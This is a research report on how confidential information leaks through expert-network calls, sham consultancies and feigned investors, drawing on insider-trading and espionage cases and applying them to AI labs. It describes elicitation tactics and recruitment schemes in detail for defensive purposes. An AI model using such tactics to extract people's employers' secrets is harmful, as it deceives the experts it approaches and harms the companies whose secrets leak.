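Mathew Martoma's case is a better guide to what can go wrong at a large network, because he met his source through GLG and nobody charged GLG with wrongdoing. Martoma was a portfolio manager at a division of the hedge fund SAC Capital. He was following bapineuzumab, an experimental Alzheimer's drug that two listed companies, Elan and Wyeth, were developing. GLG put him in touch with Sidney Gilman, a University of Michigan neurologist who chaired the safety monitoring committee for the drug's clinical trial.

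Over about two years, Martoma and Gilman held around forty consultations at roughly $1,000 an hour. In July 2008, the drug's developers chose Gilman to present the trial results and sent them to him. He discussed them with Martoma by phone, and two days later Martoma flew to Michigan to see him. SAC sold its shares in both companies and bet against them before Gilman presented the disappointing results at a conference on 29 July. The trades produced about $275 million in profits and avoided losses.

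Gilman did not bill for either of the two conversations about the results, so GLG, which learns of calls through its bookings and invoices, had no record of the decisive leak. GLG had introduced the two men and arranged the many hours of consultations in which they got to know each other, and after that they could phone each other directly. An AI engineer who has spoken to the same client a dozen times can also call that client without going through the network or its software.

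A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and he received a nine-year sentence. Gilman testified against him under a non-prosecution agreement. On appeal, Martoma argued that Gilman had gained nothing from the disclosure. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017 and again in an amended opinion in 2018, by two votes to one. The majority found that the long series of paid consultations was enough evidence of an exchange, even though the last two conversations were free.

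John Kinnucan ran his own research firm and paid his sources directly, so better controls at the expert networks would not have stopped him. He was the other buyer of Shimoon's information and paid about $27,500 for it, more than PGR did. He pleaded guilty in 2012 and was sentenced to more than four years in prison.

### What makes a tip illegal

Paying an expert for advice is legal, as the SEC (2011) said when it announced the PGR charges. To convict an expert of insider trading for a tip, prosecutors must show that the information was material and non-public, and that the expert broke a duty of confidentiality for a personal benefit. The personal-benefit requirement comes from the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Dirks v. SEC*, which the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* summarises.

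The person who trades is liable only if they knew enough about how they got the information. The Second Circuit set a demanding standard in 2014, when it reversed the convictions of two fund managers, Todd Newman and Anthony Chiasson. vLex's *Major Reversal Of Insider Trading Convictions After Trial* explains that the government had not proved the managers knew the insider disclosed the information for a personal benefit.

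A paid call usually makes the benefit easy to prove, because the fee is a benefit and the client knows about it. Jiau's case was harder because she collected the fees, while her sources at the chipmakers got nothing from PGR. According to a later ruling quoted in Syfert's *United States v. Jiau* (2013), one source received an iPhone, live lobsters, a gift card and a jar of honey, and another was admitted to an investment club. The club had never made that source any money, but the court accepted the chance of future profit as a benefit.

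It is harder to prove that someone knew about the breach if they weren't on the call. A portfolio manager who calls an AMD employee to ask for next week's revenue figures can hardly claim not to have known. A subscriber who finds a figure in a transcript library knows that somebody paid the expert, but may reasonably believe the expert was allowed to disclose the figure, especially if the network's compliance staff approved the transcript.

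Insider-trading law also does little to prevent aggregation. US law generally lets an analyst combine public facts with non-public details that are too minor to be material. If none of the three answers behind the previous section's compute estimate was material, a fund could probably trade on the total legally. The lab would have lost the same information as if one employee had disclosed the total, but trading on that disclosure would have been much riskier for the fund.

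### Trading on the secrets of an unlisted lab

Shares of the leading independent AI labs have only recently begun to trade on stock exchanges. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX went public in June, and Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026) counts it as an AI listing. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years.

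OpenAI is further behind. Because it expected the news to leak, it announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

An Anthropic employee who tells a fund next quarter's revenue is now in the same legal position as Longoria. It is much less risky for a former employee to share figures from 2025, because Anthropic has since published newer ones.

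A leak from a lab without listed shares can still lead to an insider-trading case. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells a client on a paid call that the company is about to halve its orders from a listed chipmaker, and the client sells the chipmaker's shares. The employee has broken a duty of confidence to OpenAI for a fee. Since 1997 the Supreme Court has accepted that misusing information entrusted by one company can be securities fraud even when the trade is in another company's shares.

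DeVore did much the same thing when he disclosed Dell's orders and clients traded shares in Dell's suppliers. Dell was publicly listed, but that had no bearing on the trades in Seagate, one of those suppliers. DeVore pleaded guilty, so no court examined the argument in his case.

The law is less clear when the other company has no dealings with the lab. An engineer might tell a client that an unreleased model can do most of what a listed software company sells, and the client might bet against the software company. In the nearest case, *SEC v. Panuwat*, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, used confidential information about Medivation to trade shares of another drug company, Incyte. Lawyers call this shadow trading. A jury found him liable in April 2024, and the judge fined him three times his profits (Baker and Erroll, 2024, *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum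 Penalty*).

The trial judge reasoned that the two companies were in the same small part of the drug market, so news about Medivation was material to Incyte. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that no federal appeals court has yet accepted the theory. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. It had not ruled when the law firm Akin described the hearing six days later.

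Much of the argument was about Medivation's policy, which barred employees from using inside information to trade in "another publicly traded company" and then listed examples such as suppliers, partners and competitors. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and that Incyte wasn't on it. According to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), one judge thought the policy's wording favoured Panuwat, while another doubted several of his lawyer's arguments. Akin thought he might at most win a new trial.

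The ruling may matter less for paid calls than for employees' own trades. Panuwat told nobody, so the SEC had to show that his trade itself broke a duty to Medivation. The engineer in the software example has already broken a duty by disclosing the secret for money, whatever the lab's trading policy says about software companies. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the information was material to the software company's investors and that the client knew about the breach.

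People can also bet on AI companies without buying shares, by using prediction markets, which take bets on future events. US authorities recently brought an insider-trading case involving these markets against a Google employee, Michele Spagnuolo. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* says the case may help settle how far American agencies can police such bets abroad. The accusation is unproven and is not about expert calls, but a client who learned a model's release date from a call could place the same sort of bet on an unlisted lab.

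The owner of a secret must rely mainly on trade-secret law against a rival lab that makes no trades. Prosecutors do bring trade-secret cases, though often over something more visible than a phone call. Asia Business Daily's *Former LG Energy Solution Researcher Referred to Prosecution* reports that South Korean police accused a battery researcher of leaking technology to an Indian scooter company after he went to work there. Unlike a job change, which leaves a public trail, a call with an undisclosed client may leave no trace that the former employer can see.

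### How investigators found the leaks

Employers did not uncover the PGR scheme. Longoria disclosed information about Western Digital and later disclosed AMD's information for about three years. The SEC said that the experts with jobs at technology companies took PGR's money without their employers' knowledge. The investigation grew out of an earlier one into the hedge fund Galleon, in which prosecutors had tapped telephones. An AI company that has never caught an employee leaking on a call may still have leaks it doesn't know about, as AMD and Dell did before 2010.

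The investigators were also lucky that some calls had been recorded. PGR promised not to record calls, and in November 2009 Shimoon told Nguyen that it "would really suck" if PGR recorded them all. But Barai has a hearing impairment, and according to Midpage his staff listened in on his calls and recorded or transcribed some of them. At Jiau's trial, prosecutors used recordings of her conversations with Barai. Without them, the case would have depended more heavily on testimony from people hoping for lighter sentences.

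The SEC's complaint relied on four confidential witnesses, and Longoria, DeVore and Shimoon all cooperated after they were caught. Jason Pflaum, an analyst who worked for Barai, pleaded guilty in December 2010 and helped build cases against others, according to the SEC (2012). The Department of Justice accused Barai and Longueuil of obstructing justice as well as insider trading (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Three Hedge Fund Portfolio Managers And One Analyst*, 2011).

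Each of these routes started from a trade or a trader. When the SEC charged the experts and PGR's staff on 3 February 2011, it put the illegal gains at nearly $6 million. Five days later it added a hedge fund and four of the people who had traded, and the total rose to more than $30 million because the SEC had traced more of the money made from the same calls.

The cases are therefore good evidence of how a leak through paid calls works, what it costs and how many years it can last, but not of how often it happens. Prosecutors chose cases they could prove, with large profits and witnesses willing to talk, and nobody knows how many lawful calls PGR arranged for each illegal one. Estimating a rate would require reviewing a random sample of calls from several networks, as well as conversations like Gilman's last two, which no network booked.

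## Counterintelligence reports on calls for undisclosed clients

Investigators in the Primary Global Research case could follow trades, but a foreign intelligence service that bought the same answers would not need to trade. Most warnings about spies and expert calls therefore come from the counterintelligence officers who protect defence companies. In 2024, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at private companies that do classified work, published a pamphlet on expert network companies. The agency explained why an undisclosed client would suit a foreign intelligence service and listed warning signs. It also said that most solicitations are legitimate, so the pamphlet warns about what spies could do but is weak evidence of how often they do it.

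### How an undisclosed client could help a spy

Networks hide their clients' names mainly to protect business deals, but an intelligence service would benefit from the same practice. Suppose it wants to know how an aircraft maker prices its parts. Without a network, it would have to find the right employees, invent a reason to write to them, and hope none of them reported it. If it sends a brief to an expert network instead, the network finds the people, screens them and agrees on a fee. The recruiter who contacts them may be honest and so have nothing to hide.

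The expert could also tell an investigator little afterwards beyond the network's name, the questions she was asked and perhaps which part of the world the client was in. If a local consultancy had booked the call, it could truthfully say that it does market research for many customers. Jonathan Pyzynski, a counterintelligence analyst at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, calls this "plausible deniability" in *Expert Networks*, a presentation to defence-industry security staff in April 2025.

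Calls are also cheap. The DCSA pamphlet quotes an article by Caleb Lisenbee, a US Air Force officer, who argues that approaching people through LinkedIn is cheap and low-risk for foreign services. *Covert Connections* reproduces a message Lisenbee received, which offered him a one-hour call about "security solutions" at a rate of his choosing, typically $200–300 an hour. At that price, a hundred calls would cost a government $20,000–30,000 in experts' fees, plus whatever the network charged. But Lisenbee gives no evidence that the message came from a foreign service, and an ordinary network could have sent the same message for an ordinary client.

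The first call may matter less for its answers than for the later requests it leads to. Lisenbee describes a consulting offer as an initial enticement, and a short paid report as a way to get a hook into a source. Writing such a report is legal in many Western countries if it contains nothing confidential. By the time the client asks for confidential information, the expert has taken its money several times and may find it awkward to refuse.

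A genuine network also has drawbacks for a spy. It keeps contracts, invoices, emails and screening answers, which investigators can demand if the network is in their country. Its compliance staff may also ask who the client is. An intelligence service that sets up a false consultancy avoids those records but has to find the experts itself.

### Warning signs in a call

Pyzynski lists disarming language, rephrased questions and abrupt changes of subject as tactics that callers have used. These are all forms of elicitation. If an engineer at an AI lab declines to say how many chips a cluster has, the caller might say he understands, chat about hiring for ten minutes, and then ask how many racks the building holds. The answer would let him estimate the number of chips.

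Some of Pyzynski's other warning signs are much less useful because they describe almost every expert call. He tells staff that requests on behalf of anonymous clients are often suspicious, and so are unsolicited requests for a one-to-one consultation tailored to the recipient's experience. An employee who followed this advice would mostly report investors and consultants. That may be acceptable for a company that makes missiles, since a false alarm takes some of a security officer's time and nobody can take back a leaked design.

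A warning sign is more useful the rarer it is among honest clients. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests comes from a foreign intelligence service, and that all of these are anonymous, as are 80% of ordinary requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 hostile ones and 7,920 ordinary ones would be anonymous, so knowing that a client is undisclosed raises the chance of espionage only from 1% to about 1.2%. Now suppose that half of the hostile requests come from a recruiter with a false profile, compared with 2% of the ordinary anonymous ones. That leaves 50 hostile requests and about 158 ordinary ones, which raises the chance to 24%. These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have published real ones, but they suggest that a recruiter's false profile should worry an expert much more than a client's anonymity.

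Questions that become more sensitive over time can be another sign. *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026), a law firm's advice to government contractors, describes requests that begin with the industry in general and gradually move towards sensitive programmes or internal processes. The expert may not recognise the risk until after disclosing something. But hedge funds benefit from the same process. Bob Nguyen of Primary Global Research, whose clients wanted to trade shares, expected experts to reveal more after repeated calls. Escalating questions are therefore good evidence that a client wants confidential information, but not that the client is a spy.

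Pyzynski tells employees who receive a suspicious message not to reply to, delete or forward it, and not to try to "turn the tables" by questioning the sender. This preserves the evidence and leaves the investigation to professionals. The advice is less helpful to someone whose employer has no counterintelligence staff.

### The Lockheed Martin case

Pyzynski illustrated these warnings with the case of a finance manager who had held a secret-level security clearance since 2014. The manager's LinkedIn page was easy to find and described his job in detail. On 23 February 2023, a representative of an expert network based abroad emailed him about a client that was looking at makers of military aircraft and wanted to understand how they negotiate. The representative offered to pay him for a one-hour voice call and asked what he would charge. He said he generally charged $100 an hour and asked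 whether the work would be recurring.

The representative then obtained or asked for his payment details and sent him a screening survey. It included questions on whether he had five years' experience in procurement or price setting, and whether he had renegotiated as a buyer with BAE Systems or Collins Aerospace, two large defence suppliers. Another question was whether he could discuss the negotiating strategies of people at different levels, from working staff to top management. The survey also had a question about what a revised proposal must contain, which he was invited to answer with a one-line comment.

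During the call, the manager learned that the client was in Asia. He was also asked how much it cost the company to source, manufacture and deliver an F-16 to the US government, a question that had little to do with negotiation. Lockheed Martin makes the F-16, a fighter jet. Pyzynski does not say whether the manager answered.

The company's counterintelligence staff intervened within 48 hours of the contact. The manager hadn't planned to report it, because he didn't know that company and government rules required him to, so the alert presumably came from the company's own monitoring. He told the staff that the F-16 question had seemed strange but not suspicious, and that he would have gone ahead if they hadn't told him not to. He had taken the yearly security refresher and training on arms-export rules.

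He agreed to report any further approaches, and over the next six weeks he received four.

| Date in 2023 | Who made contact | Subject | Client, as described to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Representative of a foreign-based network, by email | Negotiation practices, then the cost of an F-16 | In Asia |
| 13 March | A US person | Skills needed for quality roles in the defence industry | In Asia, with direct contact offered |
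| 14 March | A Pakistani national, by WhatsApp | Backgrounds, job descriptions and pay of the company's cost analysts | In Asia |
| 16 March | Another Pakistani national, by personal email | A survey on choosing transformers, resistors and capacitors | No description given |
| 7 April | A South Korean national | Cutting the cost of fighter manufacturing, and managing suppliers | A global market research firm |

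The FBI interviewed the manager, he received an adverse entry in his security record, and he resigned. The company had also found other matters he should have reported, so the calls may not have been the main reason for the outcome.

### Espionage or market research

Pyzynski left open whether a foreign government was involved. He listed "Intelligence interest?" among the outcomes of the case, and nobody has publicly identified an intelligence service behind the approaches.

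The recruiters' profiles are the best evidence of deception. Pyzynski says that their LinkedIn pages were spoofed and used stock images, and that the company could not establish whether the foreign consultants really worked for the network. The people and the means of contact also kept changing. An intelligence service whose first attempt failed might well try again under other names, and it would have good reason to prefer WhatsApp and personal email, which an employer usually can't monitor.

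A low-budget, careless expert network might behave similarly. It could hire freelance recruiters in several countries, and some of them might create fake profiles to send more messages than LinkedIn allows from one account. Pyzynski treats the later approaches as further attempts by the same network, but he doesn't explain how he connected them. They would be less surprising if they came from several networks, because a man with a prominent profile and an attractive employer would hear from several.

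The F-16 question went well beyond what the first email had described. The Pentagon announces the value of its large contracts, so anyone can work out a rough price for a fighter, but the manufacturer's own costs are confidential. A foreign government might want that figure to judge how quickly the United States could afford to replace lost aircraft. It would be more obviously useful to a rival bidding against Lockheed Martin or a supplier about to negotiate with it, since both would like to know how far Lockheed Martin could cut its price. South Korea, for example, was developing its own fighter, the KF-21, in 2023. This is only a possible motive, since neither the last recruiter's nationality nor the word "Asia" identifies a client.

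The questions about cost analysts are just as ambiguous. Consultancies sell comparisons of how companies staff and pay their departments, and need job descriptions to make these comparisons. An intelligence service could use the same answers to decide whom to approach next. As Pyzynski quotes the message, its questions were about kinds of people, not names, which is slight evidence that they came from a consultancy.

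The survey about electronic components does not fit a patient spy well. The manager worked in finance, in a job that Pyzynski describes as non-technical. An intelligence service that had studied him would probably not have asked him how to choose a capacitor, but someone working through a list of Lockheed Martin employees might have.

A business may instead have been trying to get a competitor's confidential costs through a network that didn't ask many questions. That would explain the false profiles, the Asian clients and the F-16 question without involving a government, and it seems at least as likely as state espionage. An investigator would need to know who paid the network and who received the notes to decide between the two explanations, and the FBI may have that information.

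Pyzynski chose this case to teach security staff what to look for, so it is probably more alarming than a typical approach. But the strongest cases may be classified, and a company would not be allowed to put those on slides.

Official statistics on such approaches have similar problems. DCSA (2026) reported that "exploitation of experts" accounted for 21% of the reported attempts to collect information from companies that do classified work. Only résumé submissions were more common, at 28%. Entities from East Asia and the Pacific were responsible for 43% of reported incidents, the most of any region.

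The 21% covers paid consultations and other ways of soliciting specialists, and could include false recruiters who don't use expert networks, so it isn't the share that came through those networks. The figures also depend on what employees choose to report. If DCSA teaches them to be suspicious of consulting offers, they will report more of those offers, whether or not spies are sending more. The region that includes China also includes Japan and South Korea, two American allies with large industries of their own.

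Lisenbee says that DCSA received more than 26,000 suspicious contact reports from contractors' facilities in the 2022 financial year, though only some involved social media. The announcement of the 2026 figures gives neither the number of reports that investigators confirmed as espionage nor the number of honest consulting offers that the same employees received. Without both numbers, no one can work out how dangerous a typical offer is.

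### What carries over to AI staff

The Lockheed Martin case is more relevant to AI companies than its setting suggests, because none of the recorded questions were about classified information. They were about costs, negotiations, staffing and the choice of parts, and AI labs have secrets about all of these. A finance manager at a lab could receive almost the same email. The survey might include a question about whether she had renegotiated with Nvidia or a cloud provider, and the strange question might be about how much the company spends to train and run its newest model.

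Her position would change once she received it. People with US security clearances must report certain foreign contacts to the government under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, and their employers have duties as well. FISWG's *Suspicious Contacts*, guidance for defence contractors from a Florida group of security professionals, says that any attempt by a person of any nationality to get unauthorised access to classified information or to compromise a cleared employee counts as a suspicious contact. Some AI employees hold clearances for government work, but most of a lab's secrets are not classified. An employee without a clearance who gets a suspicious call about training costs has to report it only if her employer requires it.

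Export rules also affect defence workers more than AI researchers. Under US arms-export law, explaining controlled technical data about a weapon to a foreigner can count as an export, even if both people are in the United States. A Lockheed Martin engineer could therefore break the law on a call with an honest foreign client. An AI researcher who describes how a lab mixes its training data would more likely be breaking a contract, and perhaps trade-secret law. Chip engineers are closer to defence workers, because US export rules also cover some technology for designing and making advanced chips.

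These rules matter partly because they give the employer a reason to watch. Lockheed Martin had counterintelligence staff, an alert that worked without the manager's help, and the threat of a lost clearance to encourage him to cooperate. Even so, it probably learned of the later approaches by WhatsApp and personal email only because he reported them. An AI lab can monitor its own email system, but it has less leverage over an employee and almost no way to make a former employee report a call. Ouellette points out that former government staff are attractive targets too, because they still know how an institution works.

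That knowledge probably loses value faster at an AI lab. Two intelligence specialists at the US Air War College told Lisenbee that five-year-old information can still be highly valuable to an adversary. This is plausible for the F-16, since fighter jets stay in service for decades, but most of what an AI engineer knew about training models in 2021 is now obsolete.

Applying the defence rules to AI labs would produce a huge number of reports about colleagues and relatives, because the labs would have to report foreign contacts and many AI researchers are foreign nationals or work with them every day. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, proposes a lighter approach in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the US House intelligence committee. He argues against turning every promising start-up into a classified defence contractor.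 He would have the government offer important technology companies threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact and voluntary security assessments, with stronger duties for those that receive classified information or sensitive contracts.

Feith stresses hacking, insiders who steal files, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers) as threats to AI labs, but doesn't mention expert networks. His example of an insider is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. An intelligence service with good hackers and willing insiders might want expert calls mainly for smaller jobs, such as finding out which files are worth stealing or who has access to them.

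### Warnings to AI and chip companies

The DCSA pamphlet appears to have no public counterpart written for AI or chip companies. Western agencies have issued several related warnings, mostly to people who work for governments. In April 2025, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of USG Employees* warned current and former government employees about foreign intelligence entities that pose as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. That November, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, warned members of parliament about headhunters and cover companies working for China (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*).

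In June 2026, the FBI, MI5 and agencies from allied countries issued a joint warning about recruitment through LinkedIn and similar sites. According to South China Morning Post's *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat* (2026), it concerned people with access to classified information. But in a passage quoted by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the warning describes a wider range of information that recruiters want, including "privileged military, political and economic intelligence". An AI lab's plans might well qualify as economic intelligence, but an engineer without a security clearance could easily conclude that the warning didn't apply to them.

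Companies do receive other, more general advice. *Think before you link*, a campaign by Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), tells staff to report unknown profiles to a security manager and remove them from their networks. This would help against a false recruiter, but it is harder to apply to expert networks, whose genuine recruiters are also strangers. NCSC advises companies to find out whom they are working with before entering a partnership, including whether the partner has links to foreign militaries, police or security services. An expert on a call for an undisclosed client cannot find this out, and her employer can't either unless the network is willing to tell the company.

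An FBI official has warned industry that seemingly harmless tasks can lead to requests for proprietary information, according to the law firm Steptoe's client note *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*. The warning is about economic espionage in general, but it describes the risk of repeated calls well.

The closest equivalent may come from South Korea, which has two of the world's largest makers of memory chips. In December 2023, an official of its National Intelligence Service said that industrial spies were disguising themselves as "advisory and research services" (Daum's *Industrial spies become more sophisticated, intelligent*). The official was discussing technology theft from companies, so the warning applies to chip engineers in a way that most of the American and British warnings do not. But it covers only spies who pose as research services.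 An engineer could catch them by carefully checking that an expert network is genuine, but that check could miss a spy who hires a real network.

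## Sham consultancies and foreign agents posing as investors

Checking that a consulting firm exists helps only against fake firms. A foreign government or dishonest competitor could hire a real expert network under a false identity, deceiving both the network and the expert. It could also set up a sham consultancy that imitates paid consulting to obtain information without revealing its sponsor. Or it could pose as an investor, or work through a real fund, and ask a company's managers for information directly.

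American investigators have shown that lying to a real network's expert can elicit unpublished information. A witness cooperating with them pretended to represent a client of Primary Global Research, and Walter Shimoon told him about the next iPhone's cameras. The evidence that intelligence services also pose as clients consists mostly of official warnings and China's accusations against foreign clients. The recruiters who approached the Lockheed Martin manager may have used a real network in this way, or may only have pretended to work for one. The evidence about sham consultancies is stronger and includes a conviction.

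### The 13 seized websites

On 10 June 2026, US authorities seized 13 domains that they said belonged to sham consultancies. According to the Justice Department, citing an FBI affidavit, the operators began building the websites in November 2023 and gave their firms names such as Centrik Global Consulting and Pulse Wave Global. They advertised generic "consulting" jobs for current or former US government and military employees, who would provide expertise to unspecified clients. The advertisements appeared on Upwork, Wellfound, Hubstaff Talent, Expertia AI and Post Job Free.

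The operators paid relatively large sums for research reports. They used Telegram and other encrypted apps and pressed candidates for "exclusive" or "insider" information that the candidates had a duty to protect. They also had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements, which made the firms look legitimate and may have discouraged recruits from asking a colleague whether the work seemed normal.

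A careful applicant could have recognized at least one of the firms as fake. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) that the firm's supposed staff had the same names as characters in the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*. But the operators also stole real people's identities, and an applicant who looked up one of those names might have found a real career.

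The FBI learned of the websites from people the operators had targeted. *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (Tucker, 2026) quotes an FBI official, Dan Wierzbicki, as saying that some of these people thought it strange to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online payment system. A sham consultancy that paid from an ordinary company bank account would have given its recruits less reason to call the FBI. The bureau believes other such websites exist, and it can't know how many people wrote reports without noticing anything wrong.

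The evidence that the firms were fake is stronger than the public evidence about who ran them. A judge can approve a seizure warrant on probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The Justice Department called the operators "suspected Chinese agents" in its headline, and reported that the operators deny any foreign government was involved. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that allegations of Chinese espionage were "entirely fabricated". Who sponsored the firms matters less to an employer than to a prosecutor, because a confidential report sent to a fake firm has leaked no matter who paid for it.

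The owner of a seized domain can register another. FDD cites a Russian influence operation that recreated its websites within 24 hours of a US seizure in 2024.

Prosecutors could not easily use the legal basis for the seizure against a website that targeted AI companies' staff. The court's docket entry, *Order Unsealing as Specified* (2026), lists the case under the federal law on bribing public officials, and an engineer at a private lab is not a public official. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on trade-secret, economic-espionage or fraud law instead, and would then need the lab's help to show what was secret.

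### The Five Eyes bulletin and China's reply

On 3 June, a week before the seizure, the domestic security services of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published the warning about LinkedIn recruitment mentioned earlier. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, as the bulletin is called, accused China's military intelligence services of posing as consultancies, think tanks and recruitment firms, and described how a typical approach develops.

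A recruiter advertises for a foreign-policy or defence analyst, then ranks the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. The applicant writes a trial report, sometimes after a video interview, on a subject such as trade or China's relations with another country. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information for the next report, and usually moves the conversation to an encrypted app. The recruit receives between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for each report, often from a stranger's account.

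According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, recruiters are moving from messaging targets on LinkedIn to waiting for people to answer advertisements. This gets around the usual advice to be wary of unsolicited messages, because the applicant makes first contact. Recruiters also get CVs from people they never hire. If a sham firm advertised for consultants on AI data centres, applicants might describe unannounced projects to show that they were qualified.

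The trial report gives a recruit a harmless reason to start. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) reprints a 2024 case study of bogus consultancy work in which the questions slowly became more sensitive. By the time candidates realised what was happening, they had often shared information they would otherwise have withheld.

Many applicants have no access to classified material, but the agencies say that China can still combine what these applicants know about policy or military bases with more sensitive reporting. Such aggregation would work just as well with information from a lab's suppliers.

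These sham consultancies resemble an expert network in some respects, but they differ at several points that an expert can see:

| | Ordinary expert call | Sham consultancy, as US and allied agencies describe it |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The network writes to the expert | The recruit answers an advertisement |
| Work | Usually an hour of conversation | A series of written reports |
| Client | Often undisclosed | Unspecified |
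| Confidential information | The expert promises to withhold it | The recruiter presses for it |
| Payment | The network pays for the expert's time | Often a stranger's account or cryptocurrency |

They share only one feature, an undisclosed client. Pressure for confidential information is a much better warning sign, but some recruits will face it only after writing several reports.

China rejected the accusation. At a press conference on 4 June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said it was "ironic" that the Five Eyes, which she called the world's largest intelligence network, should accuse China of spying, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* (2026). In a statement to The Record, the ministry called the allegation "malicious slander". Neither reply addressed the method that the agencies had described,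 but the agencies' bulletin contained no names or case numbers, which left China little to answer. The agencies said that some people who supplied information had faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances, but they did not say how many.

The FBI took part in both the bulletin and the seizure, so the two are not independent. The methods in both are so similar that the agencies may have been describing some of the same websites.

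### Dickson Yeo

The case of Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean academic known as Dickson Yeo, is firmer evidence because he pleaded guilty. According to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*, Yeo was working with Chinese intelligence officers by 2015, first against other Asian countries and later against the United States. In 2018 he created a fake consulting company with the same name as a prominent American firm and advertised jobs under its name. Ninety per cent of the CVs he received came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed the most interesting CVs to a Chinese intelligence operative.

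Using a real firm's name would defeat a quick check, because an applicant who searched for the name would find the real firm's long and respectable history. To discover the deception, the applicant would have to get the real firm's contact details from somewhere other than the advertisement and ask it whether it was hiring.

Yeo also searched a professional networking site. On his handlers' advice, he looked for people who were short of money or unhappy at work, and paid them to write reports that he said were for clients in Asia. The Lockheed Martin manager's callers described their client in almost the same way, but this is a weak connection, since honest consultancies have many clients in Asia too.

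News reports disagree about whether Yeo's material was classified. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that he recruited officials to provide classified information, while India's The Tribune described what he passed on as valuable but unclassified. According to NTD, the subjects included a military aircraft programme and the withdrawal of US troops from Afghanistan. Yeo's guilty plea does not settle the question, because his offence, acting for a foreign government without notifying the US Attorney General, does not depend on whether the information was classified. The Tribune's version fits the charge better, since prosecutors could have brought more serious charges if they could prove that he obtained classified documents, though they might have dropped those charges in return for his cooperation.

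If The Tribune is right, an intelligence service bought years of reports that contained no classified information, and presumably found them worth the money. That would make the case more relevant to AI companies, whose secrets are mostly unclassified.

Police arrested Yeo at an airport in November 2019, about four years after he began working with Chinese intelligence. Dawn reported that the judge sentenced him to 14 months, partly because he had cooperated, and credited him with the 11 months he had already served. The maximum sentence was ten years.

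Someone posing as a consultant may not need a company. FDD cites a *New York Times* report from May 2026 about a man who claimed to be a Singaporean business consultant. He offered $10,000 to a staff member of the US House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party for information about the committee's work. Anyone who knew what expert networks pay should have found such a large offer odd.

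### What an investor can learn without investing

Someone posing as an investor approaches the company itself, which may hand over its secrets voluntarily. In July 2024, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) warned technology start-ups that foreign investors may seek proprietary data under the guise of due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying a stake (*Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*).

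Honest investors need a lot of information for these checks. They commonly read customer contracts, compare costs with forecasts and question senior engineers, and some have a specialist examine the software. A company raising money also shares documents, so an investor can obtain material that nobody could dictate on a call, such as source code or a complete list of training data.

Documents also remove the need to combine information from several experts. In the earlier compute example, a client needed two experts to work out how many chip-hours a training run had used. A start-up's cloud bill would show that total. An investor about to risk money on the company's research could also reasonably ask why it had abandoned a particular method, and receive a careful account of every failed experiment.

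If the investor then withdraws, the company has given up its secret without getting the money. According to the NCSC, some American and European firms have alleged that China-based investors did this. But honest investors also often withdraw after due diligence, because its purpose is to find reasons not to invest. A withdrawn offer is therefore poor evidence of theft unless the company's data later turns up in a competitor's product.

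The NCSC's most detailed example is an unnamed British firm that agreed to a takeover by an investor in China. The firm began transferring technology in exchange for part of the sale price, but the investor later abandoned the deal, leaving the firm facing bankruptcy. The transfer went beyond due diligence, since the two sides had already agreed to a sale.

The firm may have been Smiths, a British company that Computer Weekly says went into administration (an insolvency procedure) in early 2020. If so, it lost technology and, because of its links to China, also lost work with Western militaries and other customers. An AI start-up that sells to governments could lose customers the same way, even if its investor never misused anything.

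The NCSC also named IDG Capital, a China-based investment firm with stakes in more than 1,600 companies. The Pentagon put IDG on a list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024 over alleged military ties and removed it that December. The NCSC did not accuse IDG of taking anyone's data.

Another NCSC example is closer to an expert call. In 2023, the chief executive of an American start-up told Congress that some Chinese venture capital firms may pay start-ups' employees for technology and then fund competitors that use it. The start-up was suing defendants in China for trade-secret theft, so the chief executive had a stake in the accusation. Such an investor would not need to feign interest in the company and could reach the same employees through an expert network.

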